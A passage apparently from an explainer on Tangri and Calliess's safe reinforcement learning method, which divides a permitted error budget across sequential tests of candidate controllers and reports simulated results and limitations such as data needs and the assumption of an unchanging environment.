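Testing candidates one after another creates the same problem as choosing among 20 plans, except that the number of candidates is not fixed. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a total permitted error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test receives 1/2 of it, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, and the shares add up to 1. When a test succeeds, their full method also passes that test's share on to later tests.

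They tried the method on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs for each. For training, they used a second simulator that they had deliberately made too optimistic. The method kept unsafe replacements within the permitted 10% and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that trained directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

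The approach needs a safe initial controller that chooses its commands partly at random. If this controller never tries a command that the candidate would use, there is no data on what that command does. Extreme weights can also break the guarantee, because the method caps them and may then underestimate the cost. The researchers limit this risk by keeping each candidate close to the current controller. They name the amount of data as the main limitation. The two larger tasks had a budget of 10 million steps in the "real" environment. The guarantee also assumes that this environment stays the same over time, so it would not cover a machine whose actuators wear out.
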